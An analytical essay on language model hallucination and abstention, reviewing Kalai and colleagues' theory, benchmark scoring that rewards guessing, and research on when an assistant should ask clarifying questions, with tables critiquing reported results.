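To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half of the examples are valid statements drawn from error-free training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They then prove that

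$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{iiv}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The 2 comes from the test's even split between true and false statements. Each false statement has a weight of $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, but if the model wrongly accepts it, the model also generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the true statements that the model wrongly rejects make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its output below the $1/|E|$ threshold. True statements can fill only a little of that 10%, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so most of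 it must be false.

When the question is someone's birthday, 364 dates are wrong and only two replies are valid, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has never seen the person's birthday can't tell the right date from the others, so it gets about half of the test wrong for that person. The formula then implies that nearly all the dates it gives will be false.

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training text. This is narrower than the usual meaning, that stated confidence matches accuracy. Pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration because, if the shares differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the training loss. Later training can undo it. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining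 and less so after reinforcement learning.

The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every model must hallucinate, but they count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". For all possible models, they construct a set of true answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. This proves that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

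### What facts that appear once reveal

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how often a pretrained model will lack a fact. This rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The birdwatcher should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

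The model may well memorise those particular birthdays, even though it has seen each only once. The number of these birthdays indicates how many others the training text missed altogether, and those are the ones the model has to make up. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Einstein's birthday may account for thousands of mentions, so the share of people whose birthday appears only once could be much higher than 20%.

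The full result subtracts some correction terms. With $sr$ as the singleton rate and $N$ as the number of training examples, at least 99% of the time

$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, because the third term takes away nearly 12 points. A billion examples guarantee about 19%.

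The bound also assumes that the answers follow no pattern, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text has no errors and that users' questions have the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where real training data falls short of this ideal. The assumption about patterns limits what the singleton rate can explain. It fits the contrast between obscure birthdays and national capitals, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. But it doesn't explain the invented references that models are known for, because books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. In the *Nature* version, the researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

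Counting letters is another exception. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and reliably counted one. The question contained the facts needed, so rare training data didn't cause the failure.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to withhold dates instead of inventing them. Under right-or-wrong scoring, though, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero. Even guessing birthdays at random would earn about one point per 365 questions.

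Results from two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with errors at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
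| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and ordinary scoring penalised it for that.

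The researchers also reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

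Ten is a small sample, though developers often cite these benchmarks in their announcements. The count also gives them equal weight, although some are less relevant than others. One of the nine, IFEval, includes tasks such as writing 300 words without a comma, which give a model hardly any reason to abstain. SWE-bench is more relevant to ambiguous requests because a bug report can be unclear about what the software should do, and a model that asks for clarification gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix.

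### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing benchmarks. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what happens to a model that is 70% sure.

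| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 |

The September 2025 text mistakenly gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, where the *Nature* version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above two thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.10 points on average by ignoring the instruction to answer only above 75% confidence.

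Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT used to have one, and some Indian entrance exams have them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, so guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The proposal's new element is telling the model the penalty, which the researchers call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, no model can suit every setting, since one that guesses at 60% confidence does well when an error loses 1 point and badly when it loses 9.

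They tested the idea in February 2026 on four frontier models, again with SimpleQA. Each model answered first in the usual way and then with a simple safeguard, in which it produced two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores and may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Usual way: right / wrong / no answer | With the safeguard: right / wrong / no answer |
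|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last by accuracy, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 made about 50% more errors than it did. SimpleQA is much harder than most questions people ask, so these error rates don't apply to everyday use.

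Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty once the prompt stated the rubric. This is partly a result of the design, because when errors carried no penalty, they replaced the safeguard with one that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. With a 1-point penalty, the safeguard already improved scores when the models didn't know about the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to make the safeguard worth adopting.

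Telling the models about the penalty did have a separate benefit. With a 1-point penalty for errors and no safeguard, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because they abstained more. But the models still weren't cautious enough when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

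These models can abstain far more reliably when asked about something that doesn't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 made-up species names, with "NA" as an explicit option for unknown species. The models invented a classification in 33.6% of replies overall, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, yet its error rate on SimpleQA was 44%. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts about real people and places, whose names a model may recognise. The gap therefore fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings, where a familiar name suppressed the tendency to decline. However, the two tests also use different prompts, and a model that answered "NA" to everything would get full marks on the invented species.

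### Whether benchmark scores shape models

A benchmark can measure what a model knows without the model being trained to score well on it. Someone who wants to know how many facts a model has learned may reasonably make it guess. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations and claims only that most of them encourage guessing.

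Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so the scores affect a model even if it never trains on the benchmark. This is plausible, but they report no experiment in which a developer changed its benchmarks and got a model that guessed less. Their own results also show that developers sometimes accept a lower score despite the incentive to favour guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered without being told to.

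Users may also want a guess. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would rather have a likely title than "I don't know", while someone asking how many people a lift can hold would not. The proposal allows for this, since a target of 0 amounts to telling the model to guess. But as the researchers acknowledge, real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could account for every stated penalty and still misjudge how much an error would matter to a user who hadn't said.

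### What training for reasoning does

The argument is stronger when the model is trained directly on right-or-wrong scores, as in reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. If every training problem has a solution, the model gains nothing by learning to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this fairly directly. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, or a detail is missing. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. A reply counts as abstention if the model declines, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification, so the figures don't separate a useful question from a refusal. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

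They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each training stage, to see where the behaviour changes. Abstention generally improved with fine-tuning on example replies and then with preference training (DPO). It fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can verify. This drop is the best evidence that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, although it comes from one family of models. Preference training mostly helped here, which suggests that it isn't to blame for every kind of overconfidence.

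Questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, were an exception to that improvement. Tülu 3 got worse at these during fine-tuning on example replies, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions. If so, a developer could add more without changing the reward.

AbstentionBench's best-known result is that training for reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average. This result is based on comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each reasoning model started from the ordinary model it is compared with, so the difference must come from the additional training. But that training taught the models to imitate another model's written-out reasoning, and didn't reward them for their own answers. The comparisons therefore show that learned habits of reasoning can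 make models abstain less, but leave open how much of the drop is due to scoring.

The drop appeared even in maths, the subject these models are best at. The researchers took problems from standard tests and deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and solved the problem. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of incomplete problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort, so the pattern may not hold for all reasoning models. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

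The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but still failed to abstain. Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which rarely reported being unable to solve a maths problem. Prompting can partly correct this. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the system message to describe when a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with no significant rise in needless abstentions.

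Reasoning can have a similar effect without any additional training. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) preregistered his hypothesis and analysis and varied only the prompt. Seven models answered 31 questions meant to be unanswerable and 14 ordinary ones, five times under each of five instructions about how much to reason, for a total of 7,875 responses. Every unanswerable question had "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that option counted as correct.

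Models that had to answer directly chose it 77.1% of the time. The share fell to 66.5% with up to three steps of reasoning and to 62.1% with step-by-step reasoning of any length. Going from no reasoning to a few steps accounted for most of the drop. Accuracy on the ordinary questions barely changed.

The average combines very different results from individual models. The effect was clear in the three Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was in the same direction but not large enough to rule out chance. Reasoning made Phi-3.5, the smallest model, correctly abstain more often.

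These answers also may not all have been mistakes. Of the 31 questions, 20 are forecasts, and one of the benchmark's examples asks whether remote work in rich countries will exceed 40% by 2030. "No" may be a sensible best guess, and a model that reasons about trends before choosing it hasn't necessarily made anything up. Another example invents a type of sequence, defines it by an inequality and asks whether a particular sequence qualifies. The sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" is a defensible answer even though part of the definition is vague. Bogdan's result is good evidence that prompting some models to reason makes them commit to an answer more often, but weaker evidence that the answers are hallucinations. Because he didn't vary the training, it also doesn't show the effect of right-or-wrong rewards.

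### Why a penalty does not reward a good question

Kalai and colleagues' theory is about knowledge uncertainty. In one of their examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this answer, because whether it is wrong depends on what the user meant, which isn't in the conversation. The penalties they propose would still affect how a model handles such a request, but they wouldn't give it a reason to ask for clarification.

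Suppose the answer key for the question about the highest paid football player has a 60% chance of naming a soccer player and a 40% chance of naming an American football player. For a model with accurate information on both salaries, naming the soccer player scores 0.6 points on average under ordinary scoring. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is 0.2, so the model should still guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is −0.6, so it should not. But "I don't know", "Could you say more?" and "Do you mean soccer or American football?" then all score zero. The model learns to avoid guessing, but the score doesn't favour asking which sport the user means, the only one of these replies that would get the user an answer.

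Their newer example has the same problem. In November 2025 they asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT noted that the meaning depends on context and then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", while Claude and DeepSeek made up an investment fund and a shopping scheme. They write that a reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for more context. Their scoring method gives those two replies the same score, although only the second gives the user a way to continue. To distinguish them, a benchmark would have to let the user reply and then score the answer that follows.

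## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Double-turn preferences score a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. But if the score ignores the time users spend reading and answering questions, a model that asks about every request will usually score at least as well as one that asks selectively. A fair score has to subtract a penalty for that time from the benefit of asking.

### The rule for two readings

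Suppose a request has two readings and the likelier one is right with probability $p$. A correct answer is worth $V$ to the user, a wrong guess leaves them worse off by $L$, and reading and answering a question costs them $c$. Assume for now that the model can answer either reading and that the user's reply settles which one they meant. Guessing is then worth $V - (1-p)L$ on average and asking is worth $V - c$, so the model should ask when

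$$(1-p)L > c$$

A clarifying question is worth asking when the chance of guessing wrong, times the loss from a wrong guess, is greater than the loss from asking.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user asking about the highest paid football player means soccer, that a clarifying question takes 10 seconds to read and answer, and that a wrong answer takes 15 seconds to notice and correct. Guessing soccer loses $0.4 \times 15 = 6$ seconds on average, so the model should guess. With these times, it should guess whatever the split between the two sports, because the more likely reading is wrong at most half the time. When there are two readings, a clarifying question can save time on average only if a wrong answer takes more than twice as long to notice and correct as the question takes to read and answer.

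This assumes that the user notices the mistake. A user who wanted a striker's salary and gets a quarterback's will probably notice at once. But if they wanted the date of the first *Harry Potter* film's London premiere and got the date it opened in cinemas, they would have no reason to doubt the answer, and the harm would be whatever problems the wrong date causes them later.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old backup folder" and two folders fit that description. The agent assigns a 98% probability to one of them, but deleting the wrong one would destroy ten hours of work. The expected loss from guessing is 2% of ten hours, or 12 minutes, which is 72 times as long as a 10-second question would take. The table compares the two cases with a research report that takes 20 minutes to redo. All the times are illustrative.

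| Task | Chance of guessing wrong | Loss from a wrong guess | Expected loss | Confidence needed to skip the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the highest paid football player | 40% | 15 seconds | 6 seconds | 33% |
| Writing a report on football salaries | 40% | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 99.2% |
| The same report, after a chat about the Champions League | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 99.2% |
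| Deleting one of two folders | 2% | 10 hours | 12 minutes | 99.97% |

The last column is $1 - c/L$, from rearranging the rule. A model that asked only when its confidence was below, for example, 90% would ask needless questions about trivia and would delete the folder without checking whenever its confidence was 90% or higher.

The rule also averages the loss over all users, which hides who bears it. A model that always guesses soccer fails the same people every time. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which a system can infer some of a user's preferences from that user's other preferences, because preferences tend to be correlated. They show that asking can reduce the systematic biases this inference produces. A developer who cares about users with unusual preferences may therefore want the system to ask more questions than the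 average loss would justify.

### Users who answer vaguely or wrongly

If only a share $s$ of replies resolve the ambiguity and the rest don't help, the benefit of asking falls to $s(1-p)L$. Suppose a wrong guess about football wastes 30 seconds instead of 15. The expected loss is then 12 seconds, so a 10-second question is just worth asking. If half of all users reply with something like "the main one", the benefit drops to 6 seconds and the model should guess. The folder question is still easily worth asking, since its benefit drops to 6 minutes, which is far more than 10 seconds.

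Users' replies can also be wrong. Suppose 3% of users name the wrong folder by mistake. The agent was 98% sure that the user meant the first folder, so if the user names the second, the chance that they really mean it is only about 40%. If the agent had to delete one of the two, it should still choose the first, so no reply could have changed its decision and the question was worth nothing. But a sensible agent would ask again or leave both folders alone. Considering only whether to guess or ask therefore undervalues questions when the agent can also wait.

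Sometimes a clarifying question doesn't help because the question itself is poor. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, gives two examples. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the model little guidance, while a question about the internal state of the cache manager is one a typical user couldn't answer. The study therefore treats whether users can answer a question as part of its quality.

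A model can also avoid some questions by looking for the answer itself. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compared agents fixing software from incomplete descriptions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 explored the code first, then asked an average of about four questions, only about things they couldn't find out for themselves. Qwen 3 started asking immediately and averaged six questions, some about details it could have found in the code. It gained about as much information as the Claude models, and the extra questions did not lead to better fixes.

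### The general rule

Many requests have more than two readings, and a reply may rule out only some of them. Decision theorists worked out the general case in the 1960s under the name "value of information", in work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the user has intent $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the usefulness of action $a$ to a user with that intent. The best the model can do without asking is

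$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

A reply $y$ to question $q$ changes the probabilities to $b_y$, so the value of the question is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y|q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model should ask the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and act without asking if no question is worth its cost. Choosing questions by how much they reduce entropy sometimes leads to a different decision. A reply that distinguishes two readings of a request lowers the entropy, but it has no value if the model would give the same answer under both readings.

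In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate all of these quantities. The model states a probability for each intent, predicts how a user with each intent would reply, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible reply. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing a disease from real doctor-patient conversations (worth 10), recommending flights, and shopping from requests with details removed. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best of several hand-tuned alternatives, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until confidence passed a threshold.

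It did worst when questions were expensive. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the animal and disease tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At a cost of 0.20, the model would have done better by never asking, a mistake the calculation should prevent. The most likely cause is poor probability estimates. Dong and colleagues found that the models were reasonably calibrated about animals but less so about diseases, where each correct answer was worth ten times as much. The researchers also supplied the questions, the possible actions and the cost, so an assistant in open conversation would have more to estimate.

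Agents vary widely in how often they ask questions when the choice is left to them. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and warned them that the task might lack critical information. Across 300 sessions, behaviour ranged from asking too much, in 52% of sessions, to never asking, and no frontier model asked when questions helped most. In ordinary use, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This fits the rule, since mistakes on complex tasks waste more work, but it doesn't show that the questions were useful.

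### Estimating what the user might mean

The rule needs a probability for each reading. INTENT-SIM, which Zhang and Choi (2023) proposed in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimates these by simulating the user:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
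4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that intent, and the entropy of these shares measures the uncertainty.

In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French and asks what type of trunk the user means. Sixty percent of the simulated answers describe the back of a car and 40% a large suitcase, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two readings. A weakness appears when the model is given a clear question, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", and asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. Twenty percent of the simulated users choose nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, but most of that ambiguity seems to come from the model's own question.

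Zhang and Choi tested the method by letting a system clarify only a fixed share of requests, those with the highest entropy. Clarifying a random 10% of requests would capture about 10% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. The table shows the share of that improvement that INTENT-SIM captured. The inference task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task and model | 10% clarified | 20% clarified | 30% clarified |
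|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-3 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B Chat | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Questions, Llama 2 13B Chat | 11% | 17% | 37% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B Chat | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B Chat | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 13% | 21% | 24% |

Six of these 18 figures fall below random choice, although Zhang and Choi conclude that INTENT-SIM beats it at every budget. INTENT-SIM got between 0.50 and 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a score separates requests that clarification helps from the rest, where 0.50 is chance. It was still the best of the four methods they compared in four of the six settings. The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

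In the same paper, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions by 18.1 points when every reading counted equally, but by only 10.0 points when the researchers weighted readings by how often people seemed to mean them. Models tend to guess the most likely reading, which is usually the one people mean. Tests that treat all readings as equally likely can therefore make clarifying questions look nearly twice as helpful as they are.

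Semantic Volume, a more recent method, compares rewordings of the request instead of simulated replies. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Semantic Volume*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 expanded versions of each request and turned each version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the request is clear, the vectors should be close together. The method measures their spread as the logarithm of the squared volume of the shape they span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\phi$, the squared volume is $\sin^2\phi$, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

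Li and colleagues tested the measure on two sets of requests in which half were ambiguous. It classified 58.0% correctly on CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, and 55.7% on questions from AmbigQA, compared with 50% for guessing. The best results from simply asking ChatGPT were 57.3% and 54.9%. They did not compare the measure with INTENT-SIM, so it isn't clear which is better.

The reported F1 scores of 69.1 on CLAMBER and 67.6 on AmbigQA are only slightly above the 66.7 that calling every request ambiguous would score. Together, the F1 and accuracy figures imply that Semantic Volume flagged about 94% of the ambiguous CLAMBER requests and 78% of the clear ones. On AmbigQA, the corresponding shares were about 92% and 81%. An assistant that asked a question after every flag would interrupt around four in five users whose requests were clear. A stricter threshold would interrupt fewer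 of them but miss more of the ambiguous requests.

The same measure did considerably better when applied to a model's answers instead of the user's request. It identified a small Llama model's wrong answers to quiz questions with 72.4% accuracy. Knowledge uncertainty seems easier to detect this way than intent uncertainty, though the two tests used different data and labels.

### Scoring the whole conversation

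In July 2026, Ta and colleagues published RegretBench, which scores an assistant on the whole exchange, including when it stops asking. Each test has an ambiguous request and a hidden intent drawn at random from a list of candidates. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program works out which missing detail each question is about, and GPT-5 Nano writes the user's replies. The reward for a conversation is

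$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the assistant ends up with the right intent and 0 otherwise, $C$ is a charge for every token the assistant writes, and $P$ adds up penalties for faults such as irrelevant questions and asking again after the intent is clear.

Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's. The planner is a program that works directly with the list of intents and the questions that distinguish them. For nearly every model, reward and regret add up to almost exactly 1, so the planner must be getting a nearly perfect score and losing almost no reward for the tokens it uses. Regret therefore adds little information beyond the reward. Normalised regret is more useful because it compares the model with the best policy of answering immediately. A score of 0 means the model matched the planner, and a score of 1 means that asking gained nothing over an immediate answer.

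| Model | Right intent | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

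GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent about equally often, but Scout asked almost one more question per conversation. The benchmark's penalties for those extra questions cancelled nearly everything Scout gained by asking.

K2-Think V2's score is weaker evidence against asking too many questions than it looks. Its token cost per message was about 15 times Gemini's, probably because the benchmark counted its written-out reasoning. Without the token cost, its reward would be about 0.27. (The row adds up only if the token cost is 4.50, so 4.58 is probably a misprint.) Users don't have to read all that reasoning, and the benchmark doesn't count their replies, so $C$ measures the expense of running the model more than the burden on the user.

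The ranking depends on the penalty per token, which the paper doesn't give. At the chosen penalty, Gemini's higher success rate and GPT-4.1's shorter messages almost exactly cancel out. Halving it would put Gemini ahead by about 0.01, and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead by about 0.03.

Ta and colleagues also ran two models with simulated users who gave vague or contradictory replies.

| Model and user | Right intent | Questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
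|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Llama 4 Maverick still found the right intent almost as often, but needed more questions. Qwen asked more questions and got more intents wrong. With contradictory users, Qwen did no better by asking than by answering immediately, as the rule predicts when replies carry little information.

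The results on product searches are even less encouraging. Normalised regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so asking didn't help any of the three much, and it made Grok's results much worse. Product searches are closer to everyday use than questions about forts and political parties that share a name, but this part of the benchmark has only 377 requests.

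RegretBench cannot measure needless questions about clear requests, because it includes only requests whose wording is visibly ambiguous. It includes "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that name, but excludes "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the footballer. This makes the tests cleaner but removes cases where a model must recognise that a question isn't worth asking. Treating the remaining readings as equally likely also favours asking. The benchmark also doesn't capture how people might get bored or give up on the conversation, because GPT-5 Nano plays the user.

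### How people react to questions

Most people don't seem to mind answering good questions. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 90 people answered two questions before each recommendation. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They also asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of recommendations, compared with 19% in the group that got no questions, so they probably recovered some of the time they spent answering. But the researchers had chosen the best of three candidates for each question, and every question offered two short options, so open questions from an ordinary assistant could be more tiresome.

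Zheng and colleagues also cite a study of web search in which good clarifying questions led people to explore further, while poor ones hindered the search. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) had earlier criticised research in the field for overlooking that a question can make the answer worse.

People accept a longer wait for answers about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 participants discussed their own health questions with language models. Participants valued being asked about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Someone with a headache may not know which details to mention, so a model that doesn't ask has a high chance of guessing wrong, and advice based on a wrong guess could do serious harm.

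*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compares asking with guessing more directly. In the study, 32 people used two systems to develop criteria for judging school essays, such as "originality". One system, Attrify, asked questions until a description seemed specific enough to turn into a computer program that could score essays. The other proposed such programs at every step for people to accept, reject or refine. The systems did not differ significantly in how well people felt they could express what they meant, how much control they felt, or how much effort the work took. When asked which system they would use again, 12 people chose Attrify and 16 chose the other, but most chose the one they had used last.

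With only 32 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Their comments are more informative. One said that a question from Attrify "provoked my thought process", while another complained that Attrify kept asking whether they preferred ambiguous endings, which they had no interest in. The questions also didn't reliably make descriptions less ambiguous. By the system's own measure, a description became more open to interpretation after 46% of replies and less open after 48%. A person who is still working out what they want may answer a question by adding a new requirement, and reacting to a concrete proposal can help them as much as answering a question.

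### Stating an assumption instead

Answering with a stated assumption, such as "assuming you mean soccer", can take less time than asking. In the trivia example, a question takes 10 seconds and a correction takes 15. If the extra words take one second to read, the stated assumption takes $1 + 0.4 \times 15 = 7$ seconds on average, three fewer than the question. A silent guess takes one second less still, but that comparison assumes that users would notice a mistake without seeing the assumption. For the *Harry Potter* date, the words "in cinemas" could be the only sign that the answer is about the wrong event.

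Answering with a stated assumption also helps users who would reply vaguely to a clarifying question, because they can see the resulting answer before deciding whether the assumption is right. If the request was already clear, reading the assumption takes only a second, while an unnecessary question delays the whole answer.

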